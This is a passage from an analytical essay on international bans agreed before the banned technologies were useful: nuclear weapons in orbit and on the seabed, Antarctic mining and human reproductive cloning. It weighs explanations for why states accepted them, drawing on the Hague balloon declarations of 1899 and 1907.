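# International bans on technologies agreed before the technologies were worth using

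## What the four bans prohibit and what was possible when they were agreed

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that states agree on before anyone uses or profits from the thing it prohibits. Usually, governments negotiate only after somebody has built a weapon or opened a mine and others have objected, when the activity already has owners, budgets and defenders. In a few cases, governments acted earlier. In 1967 they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and in 1971 to keep them off the seabed. In 1991 the states that manage Antarctica prohibited mining there. From 1997 a series of international texts rejected human reproductive cloning, which means making a cloned embryo in order to produce a child.

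There is no public evidence that anyone has since done any of these things. However, reports that Russia may put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which first became public in February 2024 and resurfaced in November 2026, have cast doubt on the oldest ban. The bans' record makes them attractive precedents for people who want to stop a dangerous technology early, including some who now have advanced AI in mind. A less flattering reading is that governments found it easy to renounce things they had no use for. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what each ban covers, whom it binds, how a state can withdraw, and what the activity could have offered when the ban was agreed.

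### The texts

The Outer Space Treaty was modeled on the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which kept military bases and weapons tests off that continent. *Outer Space Treaty*, a negotiating history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists it as the second "nonarmament" treaty, after the Antarctic one. President Eisenhower proposed in September 1960 that states apply the Antarctic principles to space. States made a political commitment in October 1963, when the UN General Assembly unanimously called on them to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year.

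Its central provision is Article IV, reproduced in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2008). Each party undertakes "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, not to install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, and not to keep them in space by any other means. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the term is commonly understood to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Article IV also forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests of every kind on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit.

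The treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). All nine states that possess nuclear weapons appear in the list compiled by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023); Iran had signed without ratifying. The exit clause, meaning the provision on how a party may withdraw or how the ban may end, is Article XVI. It lets any party leave on one year's written notice without giving a reason.

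The Seabed Arms Control Treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and entered into force on 18 May 1972. Under Article I, reproduced in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), parties may not "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the ocean floor, nor launchers, stores or test facilities built specifically for such weapons. The ban applies beyond twelve miles from the coast, and within that line it does not bind the coastal state. A party may withdraw by giving three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice must state the "extraordinary events" that the party itself judges to have jeopardized its supreme interests.

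Published counts of this treaty's parties differ widely. Three governments act as depositaries, receiving and keeping other states' ratifications, and a state may file in Washington, London or Moscow. The US Department of State's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* lists 76 parties, with a note that it covers only filings in Washington, and its latest entry dates from April 1996. It therefore omits Qatar and the Philippines, which filed in London, as the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* shows, and Vietnam, which filed in Moscow. SIPRI, working mainly from the depositaries' lists, counted 95 parties as of January 2023, including Taiwan. NTI's *Seabed Treaty* page gives 169, far more than those records support. The absences matter more than the total, because France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are all missing from SIPRI's list, so the seabed ban has never bound every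 nuclear power.

The Antarctic mining ban has the bluntest text of the four. Article 7 of the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty (the Madrid Protocol) reads in full, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." This covers commercial prospecting as well as mining, everywhere south of 60 degrees South. Governments adopted the Protocol on 4 October 1991, but it did not enter into force until 14 January 1998 because every state that was a Consultative Party on the day of adoption had to ratify it first. Consultative Parties are states that have earned a vote in decisions under the Antarctic Treaty by doing substantial research on the continent. SIPRI counted 29 of them in 2023, out of 55 parties to the treaty.

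The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date. The Australian Antarctic Program, which runs Australia's research there, calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. A state also cannot ordinarily leave the ban just by giving notice. If it wants to mine, it must first try to get the ban lifted, which requires the agreement of every Consultative Party until 2048 and large majorities after that.

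No worldwide treaty bans human cloning. UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a declaration in November 1997 that reproductive cloning should not be permitted, but the declaration is not legally binding. An attempt to write a binding UN convention ended in 2005 with another non-binding declaration. The only binding treaty devoted to the subject is a protocol of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The protocol opened for signature in Paris on 12 January 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 2001. Article 1 prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being", whether the other is alive or dead. About two dozen of the Council's members have ratified it, but Germany and the United Kingdom have not, and neither the United States nor China is a party. A party can leave on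 roughly three months' notice. The protocol lets each party's law define "human being", so it does not settle whether research cloning, which means making a cloned embryo to obtain cells for research or treatment, is prohibited.

### Three meanings of "feasible"

At least one of the four bans covered a technology that already existed when the ban was agreed, so feasibility needs to be distinguished from reliability and payoff. Here, "feasible" means technically possible at the time, whether or not the thing was worth doing. "Reliable" means that people could plan around it, since engineers can often do something once, with luck and a large budget, long before that point. "Payoff" means the military, commercial or medical benefit that an activity brings to whoever carries it out.

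A bomb in orbit was within the superpowers' technical reach about five years before the Outer Space Treaty. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and FAS recounts that it was testing its first intercontinental missile the same year. In April 1961 it sent Yuri Gagarin round the Earth in a craft of nearly five tonnes and brought the capsule down again, which showed that something as heavy as a large warhead could be put into orbit and returned. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead some 400 kilometres above the Pacific. No state is known to have combined these capabilities in one weapon. A bomb in orbit would have to stay in working order for months, respond only to its owner and descend close to a particular target, and nobody had shown that one could do all three.

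The public record is less clear on whether orbital bombs were worth deploying. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, told the General Assembly in 1963 that the United States had no intention of putting such weapons in orbit. His statement is consistent with the view that they offered little, but governments make public promises for many reasons, so on its own it is weak evidence of what American military planners thought an orbital bomb could do.

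Less had been demonstrated on the seabed. The United States already had submarine surveillance equipment fixed to the ocean floor, and according to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* it regarded the equipment as essential to its defence. States could therefore install and run military hardware there. A nuclear launcher would be a much bigger project, and no state is known to have built one, so its reliability can only be guessed at. The fear at the time was about what oceanography might make possible. President Nixon said in March 1969 that a treaty would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start".

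American negotiators also argued, when discussing verification, that any structure able to handle nuclear weapons would be large and elaborate, and that installing it would take a great deal of activity that is difficult to conceal. They added that one or two weapons would not be worth the violation. If they were right, seabed launchers offered little military benefit. The attraction of a launcher on the ocean floor is that an enemy does not know where it is, and it would lose most of that advantage if its construction were observed. However, the negotiators were defending a treaty with light inspection rules, so they had a reason to stress how visible a violation would be.

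Antarctic mining looked technically possible, since companies had long mined in the Arctic and geologists had found coal and iron-bearing rock in Antarctica. But working there year after year would have been difficult, because ice covers about 98 per cent of the continent and sea ice closes most of the coast to ordinary shipping for much of the year. Nobody had identified a deposit that would repay the expense. States nevertheless spent years negotiating rules for the industry, and in June 1988 they adopted a convention to regulate mining, on the assumption, as the Australian Antarctic Program puts it, that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. Some of them must have thought that mining could become profitable one day, since governments do not usually spend years negotiating rules for an industry they are sure will never exist.

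A single experiment changed the debate about cloning. In July 1996 a sheep called Dolly was born at the Roslin Institute in Scotland. The scientists had taken a cell from the udder of an adult ewe and fused it with an egg from which they had removed the genetic material. They grew the resulting embryo for some days and placed it in a surrogate mother. They did this with 277 eggs and got one lamb. The experiment showed that an adult mammal could be cloned, but with a failure rate that would be unacceptable for producing children. Nobody had cloned a human. Reproductive cloning would probably benefit only the small number of people who could have a genetically related child in no other way. Research cloning had a larger potential benefit because it might provide cells for treatment, which is largely why governments found it much harder to agree about.

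| Ban | What had been demonstrated at signature | Expected payoff | Exit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Return of heavy craft from orbit; a nuclear explosion in space; no known orbital bomb | A bomb already overhead in a war; the United States denied any plan to deploy one | One year's notice, no reason needed |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971) | Fixed surveillance equipment; no known nuclear launcher | Launchers an enemy could not find, if a state could hide the building work | Three months' notice, with a statement of "extraordinary events" |
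| Mining in Antarctica (1991) | Coal and iron-bearing rock; no mine and no deposit worth working | None at the time; possible later | No expiry; lifting the ban takes unanimity until 2048, large majorities afterwards |
| Human reproductive cloning (Council of Europe protocol, 1998) | One sheep from 277 eggs; no human | A genetically related child for a small number of people | About three months' notice |

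The orbital ban therefore came after what it prohibited had become technically possible, and the cloning ban came just after an experiment had made it plausible that what it prohibited could be done. All four bans came before anyone was earning money, winning wars or treating patients by doing what they prohibited. It is much harder, however, to establish that nobody expected to benefit in these ways than that nobody yet had.

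### What a state gives up by signing

Two terms help describe that gap. Anticipated value is the payoff a government expects from an activity when it agrees to a ban. Realized value is the payoff the activity later turns out to offer. Only anticipated value can explain why a government signed, because the realized value was not yet known. Realized value affects whether the ban lasts, and it can change a lot over time. Ore that was worthless in 1991 may be worth mining in 2048. A nuclear weapon in orbit, which people in the 1960s thought of mainly as a threat to cities, would now have thousands of satellites within range. Where a ban holds, nobody can observe the realized value directly, so one has to infer it from states' related actions, such as building substitutes or asking for exceptions.

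The cost of acceptance is what a state expects to lose by joining a ban, compared with what it would otherwise have done, so it depends on the state's plans. If Stevenson's statement was an honest account of American plans, the United States gave up almost nothing in 1967, however capable its rockets were. A state with worse rockets that firmly intended to use them would have given up more.

Even a state with no plans to use a technology may want to keep the option, so it matters how easily it can leave a ban. A government can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice, which means that joining delays its option rather than ending it. The Antarctic mining ban is the hardest of the four to leave, and by that measure joining it meant giving up the most. Mining was also the activity for which a future market was easiest to imagine, so the strict terms are surprising if governments were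 simply renouncing things they did not want.

States can also give up less by limiting which activities a ban covers. The Arms Control Association points out that the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit ballistic missiles from carrying nuclear warheads through space, so the superpowers kept the weapons they relied on most. Article IV's provision on orbit mentions only weapons of mass destruction, though some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a bar on all weapons in space.

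Parties to a ban can still disagree about its scope years after it is signed. When Canada joined the seabed treaty in 1972, it declared that Article I should not be read as giving any state a right to place other kinds of weapon on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, and that only Canada could place such weapons on its own continental shelf. West Germany replied in 1976 that Canada's declarations gave it no rights beyond those it already had, and that whatever the treaty did not prohibit remained as lawful as before. Both statements are in the UK government's list.

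There are three rival explanations of why states accepted these bans. The first is that they gave up little or nothing they wanted, and the treaties wrote down decisions that governments had already reached on their own. The second is that states acting before anyone has an arsenal or an industry to protect don't yet know which of them a rule will help or hurt, so they can accept terms that the eventual winners would refuse. The third is that someone did want the banned option, but pressure from other governments, scientists or the public made it too politically damaging to keep.

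## The view that states gave up nothing they wanted

The historian Walter McDougall concluded in *The Heavens and the Earth* that the Outer Space Treaty was "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. The book draws on American and European archives and interviews with many participants in the space race. McDougall wrote that diplomats had celebrated as if, without a treaty, squads of astronauts and cosmonauts would have gone to the Moon with flags and ray guns to fight a colonial war. Buono quotes both remarks in *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, and points out that McDougall was writing during the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence plan of the 1980s. McDougall's criticism was limited to weapons, and he credited the treaty with opening space to developing countries.

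The political scientist Everett Dolman (2002), in *Astropolitik*, called the treaty a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. His view differs slightly from McDougall's, because if the treaty checked the Soviet Union, it restrained at least one side. But Dolman agrees that neither superpower sacrificed anything it much cared about, and the speed of the talks fits that. Delegates met in Geneva on 12 July 1966 and finished on 16 September, with a recess of nearly six weeks. This is modest evidence, however, because the General Assembly had already settled the substance of the weapons clause in 1963.

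### Royse's rule

M. W. Royse expressed similar scepticism long before spaceflight, in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928). Royse examined the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 to find out whether governments had ever limited a weapon that worked, and concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". In 1899 governments banned the dropping of projectiles from balloons, which were then practically worthless for bombing, but did not restrict high-explosive shells, shrapnel or torpedoes. They were under unusual public pressure. The Tsar had called the conference to limit armaments, the press had turned it into a "peace" conference, and the public's expectations embarrassed the delegates. On limiting armaments, they passed only a resolution that governments should examine the question.

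Royse's best example is the explosive bullet. The Russian army adopted it in 1863 to blow up ammunition wagons, and by 1867 had a version that exploded even on hitting something soft. The Russian government feared that armies would use it against soldiers and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868, where states banned explosive projectiles weighing less than fourteen ounces. Nobody had yet fired one in war. In the First World War explosive bullets proved useful in air combat, and in 1923 a commission of jurists drafting rules for air warfare allowed them again.

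A sceptic would expect any preemptive ban to follow this pattern, with states agreeing easily while the weapon has no use and changing their minds once it has one. But the example is weaker than Royse made it seem. Governments never adopted the 1923 rules, and even the draft lifted the ban only for fighting by or against aircraft. Royse also conceded that the Hague conferences did not prove any constant principle. The rule can easily become circular, too. Anyone who treats a ban as proof that the weapon was ineffective will never find an exception, so evidence of a weapon's usefulness has to come from outside the treaty.

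### What a good compliance record shows

Royse tried to explain which treaties states sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, asked what we can learn from states keeping the treaties they sign. They were answering scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and who inferred that enforcement matters little.

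Downs and colleagues replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that kept its budget, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with less time to rehearse will probably pick easier pieces, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes. Similarly, governments rarely put great effort into negotiating treaties that they expect states to keep breaking.

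Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A state's cost of acceptance is how much it thinks it loses by that departure. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and promise each other equal cuts. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if cheating brings retaliation lasting two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

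On this model, a treaty that holds without any threat of retaliation must require very little. The Outer Space Treaty sets no penalties, but that doesn't show how much it required, because states can retaliate even when a treaty doesn't provide for it. If one superpower had put bombs in orbit, the other could have done the same.

On this view, several arms treaties mostly formalized what states already planned to do. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, the follow-up agreement, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Its proponents see the same pattern in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it.

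But their measure is awkward to apply to a preemptive ban. They suggest estimating what states would otherwise have done from either the situation at signing or the trend before it, and they admit that both estimates are crude. No state is known to have had a bomb in orbit in 1967, and there was no upward trend, so by either estimate the ban required no change. The same would be true of a ban on a weapon that every major power would otherwise have deployed ten years later. The measure gives zero for both a pointless ban and a very successful one, and the only way to tell them apart is to find out what governments were planning.

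### The argument in premises

Put together, the sceptics' case runs as follows:

1. States agree to a ban only when the cost of acceptance is close to zero.
2. When states agreed to these bans, the cost was close to zero.
3. Their agreement therefore shows nothing about whether states would give up a technology they valued.

States have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they wanted, so the view is false as a strict rule. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which the great powers prized. According to Downs and colleagues, arms control scholars agree that it was the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Royse, by contrast, counted whatever the Washington conference achieved as conforming with military utility,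 which shows that the idea can be interpreted broadly enough to cover even this treaty. Downs and colleagues also accept that some agreements that required large changes from states have worked with little enforcement. The strategic arms reduction agreements at the end of the Cold War cut the warheads they covered by about 40 per cent, although by then the Soviet system that had built many of them was collapsing.

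The sceptics can make a weaker claim, that states usually refuse bans that would require them to give up something valuable, and keep most of their argument. Even a tendency to refuse would produce a selection effect, because the surviving treaties would mostly be ones that required little sacrifice. Anyone who studied only those treaties would overestimate how well states restrain themselves. The refusals are easy to forget because they leave no treaty behind. In 1856 the United States would not join a ban on privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy merchants, because privateers made up for its small navy. In 1932 it proposed abolishing all bombing aircraft, and other governments rejected the idea.

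However, a selection effect is only a reason to distrust a sample. It makes it more likely that states gave up little by agreeing to a given ban, but it doesn't prove that this was true of the ban on orbital weapons or Antarctic mining. For that, the sceptics need evidence about what states gave up under these bans.

### Distant payoffs

One reason to think the bans cost little is that the payoffs were far off and might never have arrived. People usually value a benefit less if it is uncertain, and less again if they have to wait for it. Economists combine the two by multiplying the payoff by its probability and then discounting it for each year of delay:

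present value = payoff × probability ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a technology would be worth 100 to a state if it worked, and that the state discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, the rate Downs and colleagues use in their tariff model. A 10 per cent chance of that payoff in 25 years is worth about 3 today, while an 80 per cent chance of it in 5 years is worth about 63. A government could give up the distant payoff without much thought but would strongly resist giving up the near one, even though the technology is equally valuable in both cases once it exists.

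Most of that difference comes from the odds. Cutting the probability from 80 to 10 per cent divides the value by eight, while the extra twenty years divide it by only about 2.7. The estimated loss from accepting a ban can therefore depend heavily on how likely a government thinks the technology is to prove useful, and people inside the same government may disagree about that. Buono describes American air force officers who saw orbit as the new high ground and wanted weapons there. They would not have estimated the loss from the orbital ban at close to zero.

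### Why anyone negotiated

The main objection to the sceptics' view is that when a weapon is distant and uncertain, both what a state gains from a ban and what it gives up are smaller. A state gives up a weapon largely so that its rivals will give it up too. Suppose that having the weapon would be worth 100 to a state, and that a rival having it would do the state 120 of harm. If the weapon is certain and immediate, a ban that applies to both is worth 20 to the state. With an 80 per cent chance of the weapon arriving in 5 years, the ban is worth about 12.5 today. With a 10 per cent chance in 25 years, it is worth about 0.6.

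On these assumptions, a longer wait before a weapon is usable can't turn a bad bargain into a good one, because it reduces what a state gives up and what it gains in the same proportion. But it can make a good bargain too small to be worth negotiating. If the effort of negotiating outweighs any gain smaller than 1, a government should negotiate over the near weapon and ignore the distant one. The small sacrifice may explain why few people fought hard against these bans, but it doesn't explain why anyone proposed them.

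A distant payoff also does not guarantee that states will sign. A 1979 treaty would have declared the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind". The leading space powers stayed out, even though nobody was close to mining the Moon and joining seemingly meant giving up very little. Buono attributes the treaty's failure to American and Soviet insistence on a right to exploit those resources.

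The sceptics answer that governments immediately gained prestige and détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. Buono reports, but does not share, the view that the Outer Space Treaty was "low-hanging fruit", an easy way to show that détente could survive the Vietnam War. The American, Soviet and British governments signed it at a ceremony in the White House, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0. Dolman describes the negotiations as a competition over "who could out-cooperate whom".

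Dolman also identifies a strategic reward in denying enemies any important territory that a state can't control itself. The introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment*, by the US Navy captain J. O. Fisher, contains a much earlier example of this thinking. In 1804 the British government hired the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop underwater weapons, and in October 1805 he blew up a ship in a demonstration. Six days later the Royal Navy won the Battle of Trafalgar, and the government soon lost interest. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, had already called the prime minister a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that "they who commanded the seas did not want". By the 1920s Britain wanted to outlaw submarines altogether.

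The wish to deny rivals a technology explains why the leading power might want a ban, but not why less advanced powers would agree to one. Both superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty. Either each believed that the other would gain more from bombs in orbit, or neither knew which of them would gain more. The argument from early timing starts from the second possibility.

Prestige is a more plausible reward, but it doesn't fit the sceptics' view very well. A government earns credit for renouncing a weapon only if other people care whether it does. If they care, refusing to sign will probably hurt it, and the sceptics are then close to saying that political pressure removed the option. Buono adds that the treaty grew out of a decade of legal debate about what to forbid in space, and that developing countries shaped its terms. A superpower publicity exercise would have needed neither the debate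 nor those countries' influence. Détente also can't explain the bans on Antarctic mining and cloning, which governments agreed as the Cold War was ending or after it had ended. The sceptics would have to find some other immediate reward in each case, and if they can always find one, their explanation becomes very hard to test.

### What the view predicts

If states sign only bans that make them give up little, they should write those bans to exclude the uses they value. The Outer Space Treaty fits this well. It left both superpowers free to develop anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and two days before the signing the Soviet Union successfully tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, a weapon that enters an orbital path and comes down before circling the Earth once. But narrow scope is weak evidence for the sceptics, because states that did want the banned activity would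 also have bargained for exceptions. A ban on something that a signatory was then paying to develop and meant to use would count more heavily against them.

The view also predicts that states will abandon a ban once the banned activity becomes valuable, whether by withdrawing, cheating or reinterpreting the text. Downs and colleagues thought something like this was happening in the 1990s, as the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons weakened the agreements against their spread. According to The Space Review, Dolman's *Astropolitik* goes further and recommends that the United States withdraw from the existing space regime, chiefly the Outer Space Treaty, and seize military control of low Earth orbit. Leaving a treaty that restrained nothing would achieve little, so Dolman must think this one has become a burden since 1967, although much of the complaint concerns its ban on claiming territory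 rather than its ban on nuclear weapons.

If the sceptics are right, states should withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty or violate it soon after a nuclear weapon in orbit becomes worth having. This is a useful test because a state can leave the treaty with only a year's notice. A state that wanted such a weapon and still complied would show restraint over a valuable technology, even if it gave up little by signing.

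## The view that early timing made agreement possible

A government may want a weapon and still accept a ban on it because it fears that a rival will get the weapon first or build a better one. Under the argument from early timing, each state gave up a chance at something valuable, and in return it no longer had to fear falling behind.

### Not knowing who will lead

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan set out the underlying idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book about constitutions. People choosing a rule that will last for decades cannot tell whether it will mostly help or hurt them, so they have a reason to prefer one that works tolerably well for everybody. Brennan and Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty. The philosopher John Rawls had earlier used a thought experiment that asked what rules people would choose if they knew nothing about their own place in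 society. Brennan and Buchanan were describing uncertainty that people really face, which grows the longer a rule will last and the more cases it covers. In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements on natural resources and the environment, arguing that governments unsure of their future interests find it easier to settle on terms that look fair to all of them.

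An invented example shows how this could produce a ban. Two states could each develop a weapon. Whichever leads will gain 60, and the laggard will lose 100. A state with an even chance of being either expects:

0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20

A ban leaves each of them at 0, so both accept it. Once one state knows that it leads, it refuses, because a ban would leave it 60 worse off. The two states together would still be 40 better off with a ban, so the laggard could in principle pay the leader between 60 and 100 to give up the weapon. But the two would find it hard to agree on a price, and the laggard would find it even harder to defend the payment at home.

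Each state in this example gives up an even chance of winning 60, and it signs because it also escapes an even chance of losing 100. The sceptics' explanation, that states sign because they are giving up nothing, does not apply here.

The result depends on what the states believe about their chances. With these payoffs, a state prefers the ban as long as it thinks its chance of leading is below 62.5 per cent. If both put their chance at 70 per cent, each expects to gain 12 and refuses the ban, although they can't both be right. The weapon must also harm the laggard more than it benefits the leader. If the leader gained 100 and the laggard lost 60, an even chance would be worth 20, and neither state would want a ban even if it had no idea which would lead.

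### Nobody to defend the technology

Early timing should also make a ban easier to accept inside each government, because nobody's sales, budget or job yet depends on the technology. Military ballooning shows how quickly that can change. According to *Aerial Bombardment*, the British army's peacetime balloon detachment had only two officers and 33 aeronauts when the Boer War began in 1899, so few people would have fought to save it. Within a decade, the Lebaudy factories in France were working exclusively on airships for the army, and when the French War Ministry asked for 300,000 francs to build its third airship, it received 650,000. German aeronautical societies had 6,000 to 7,000 members by 1908.

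A government has more to lose by giving up a weapon after paying to develop it, even if it ignores lobbyists. If a weapon is worth 60 to a state and costs 50 to develop, a government that gives it up before developing it loses only 10, because it also saves the 50. Once the government has spent the 50, it can't get the money back, so it would lose the full 60 by giving up the weapon, even though neither the weapon nor the rival has changed.

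In the late 1990s, some German researchers developed a policy based on this reasoning and called it preventive arms control. In *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, the columnist Kumst describes how states with advanced technology would set up boards of scientists to monitor civilian and military research, identify potential weapons and assess their dangers before the armed forces wanted them. The boards would weigh those dangers against the military's legitimate interest in better equipment, so the policy does not assume that every new weapon should be banned.

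### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the drawback of acting early. While a technology is young, a society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

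People drafting a treaty on a future weapon can easily prohibit too little. In 1868, a group of states banned explosive bullets. In the 1890s, the British arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that caused terrible wounds by expanding inside the body instead of exploding. The British government could correctly argue that the wording of the ban did not cover it. Drafters can also prohibit too much, and then states will object to giving up harmless or useful things along with the weapon.

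It is also hard to persuade people that a weapon nobody has built is intolerable. At the Hague conference of 1899 the American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed a ban on gas shells partly because the shells did not exist yet, so nobody could prove them inhumane.

One response is to wait until just before a weapon is ready. IFSH's *New Blog post*, from a peace research institute in Hamburg, argues that the best opportunity to control autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, comes when people expect a battle-ready version soon. Drafters would then have a much better idea of what they were prohibiting. But governments would probably also have a better idea of who was ahead, which may make agreement harder to reach, because a state that knows it is leading is the most likely to refuse.

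### The balloon declaration of 1899

The best historical evidence for the argument from timing is the ban on bombing from the air, which states agreed in 1899, let lapse, and renewed in 1907 without most of the great powers. Royse used it as evidence that governments give up only useless weapons, but who voted for what, and when, fits the argument from timing at least as well.

Russia put balloon weapons on the programme of the first Hague conference. Its circular to other governments proposed prohibiting the discharge of projectiles or explosives "from balloons or by similar means", according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Balloons were poor weapons. *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, reports that when Austria besieged Venice in 1849, it sent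 up paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrian army.

But better machines were being developed, and the military delegates probably knew it. In 1884 two French engineers had flown a steerable electric airship. Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown a motor-driven one in Paris in 1898, and Count Zeppelin had begun building his first. The US government had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to work on an aeroplane that could carry a person.

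Russia wanted a permanent ban, and the sub-commission that first considered the proposal voted for one, with only France, Britain and Romania against. The American military delegate, Captain Crozier, argued that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever", and suggested limiting the ban to five years. He objected to balloons because nobody could aim from them, so the bombs might kill people who had nothing to do with the fighting. But an airship that its crew could control, he argued, might confine the destruction to places that mattered and perhaps decide a battle. The Russian delegate pressed for a ban of at least ten years, then accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

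The conference adopted the declaration on 29 July 1899. It covered balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include aeroplanes, which did not yet carry people. The drafters partly answered Collingridge's dilemma by describing what the machine would do without specifying its type. The declaration applied only in wars between its parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and Austria-Hungary among the states that ratified it. It does not list Britain, although the British delegate had supported the five-year limit. The same year Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, urged the armed forces to explore bombing from balloons because he thought superior weapons could make up for a lack of numbers.

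The declaration expired on 4 September 1905. Russia and Japan, both parties to it, had just fought each other for a year and a half without bombing from the air. They had only balloons that could not be steered, and a crew that floated over enemy lines would almost certainly have been captured, so the two countries' compliance is not evidence of restraint.

### Why the renewal failed in 1907

By the time the second Hague conference met in June 1907, France had a military airship programme. The first Lebaudy airship had flown stretches of 60 miles at nearly 25 miles an hour in 1902 and 1903. Its successor passed the War Ministry's tests and took part in bombing trials, which *Aerial Bombardment* dates to 1905. The *Patrie*, launched in 1906, was faster and once carried the prime minister, Georges Clemenceau. Germany had airships by Zeppelin and Parseval, and Britain had a single experimental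 one.

The British government, which had stayed out of the ban in 1899, now wanted it because it had come to fear that aircraft would fly over the navy that protected Britain from invasion. *The Peace Convention*, a United Press Association newspaper dispatch from that August, reports that when Belgium proposed renewal, the British delegate Lord Reay replied that land and sea were sufficient for military operations and that it would be better to leave the air free. Thirty states supported the proposal, five opposed it and nine abstained. The opponents included France and Russia, although Russia had proposed the original ban and put its renewal on the conference's programme. Germany said it would agree only if everybody did, which the German lawyer Christian Meurer considered a diplomatic way of refusing.

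Smaller states mostly voted for renewal. A French delegate, Baron d'Estournelles de Constant, thought they were mistaken, because cheap aircraft would help weak countries defend themselves against strong ones. Most of the smaller states saw only another arms race they could not afford. So even in 1907, governments disagreed about whether aircraft would favour strong or weak countries, and about which strong countries would have the best aircraft.

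The conference finally adopted a British proposal to extend the ban until the end of a third peace conference. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists 27 states that signed that October, 15 of which ratified. Britain and the United States, which both had negligible air forces, ratified in November 1909. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had ratified the first declaration, but none signed the second. In 1910 the lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to the progress each had made in aeronautics. The declaration stopped binding its parties in any war that a non-party joined, so it could not have restrained anyone in the First World War.

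France's behaviour fits the sceptics' explanation and the argument from timing equally well. It accepted the ban while bombing was impractical and refused once it had airships that could do it. Britain's behaviour is harder for the sceptics to explain. If interest in a ban simply fell as a weapon improved, Britain should have been even less willing to accept one in 1907 than in 1899. It was more willing, because the improved airships belonged to other countries. Whether a state was ahead or behind in developing airships explains both votes in 1907 better than the quality of the airships does.

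The events of 1899 support the argument from timing less well. Britain stayed out when it should have been most uncertain about who would lead. Royse also suspected that Russia proposed the ban because its own airship experiments had failed while others were succeeding. If so, Russia already believed it was behind when it started the negotiations.

The five-year limit is a bigger problem for this view. In the invented example, a state that doesn't know whether it will lead should want a permanent ban, because a temporary one only postpones a gamble that it expects to lose. Crozier and the delegates who agreed with him preferred to wait and see. They gave up almost nothing by doing so, since few of them expected a usable bomber within five years, and this is the sceptics' explanation for the agreement. The sub-commission's earlier vote for a permanent ban is better evidence that uncertainty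 can produce agreement, although many of the states in that majority could not have afforded an air fleet anyway.

### The Moon Agreement

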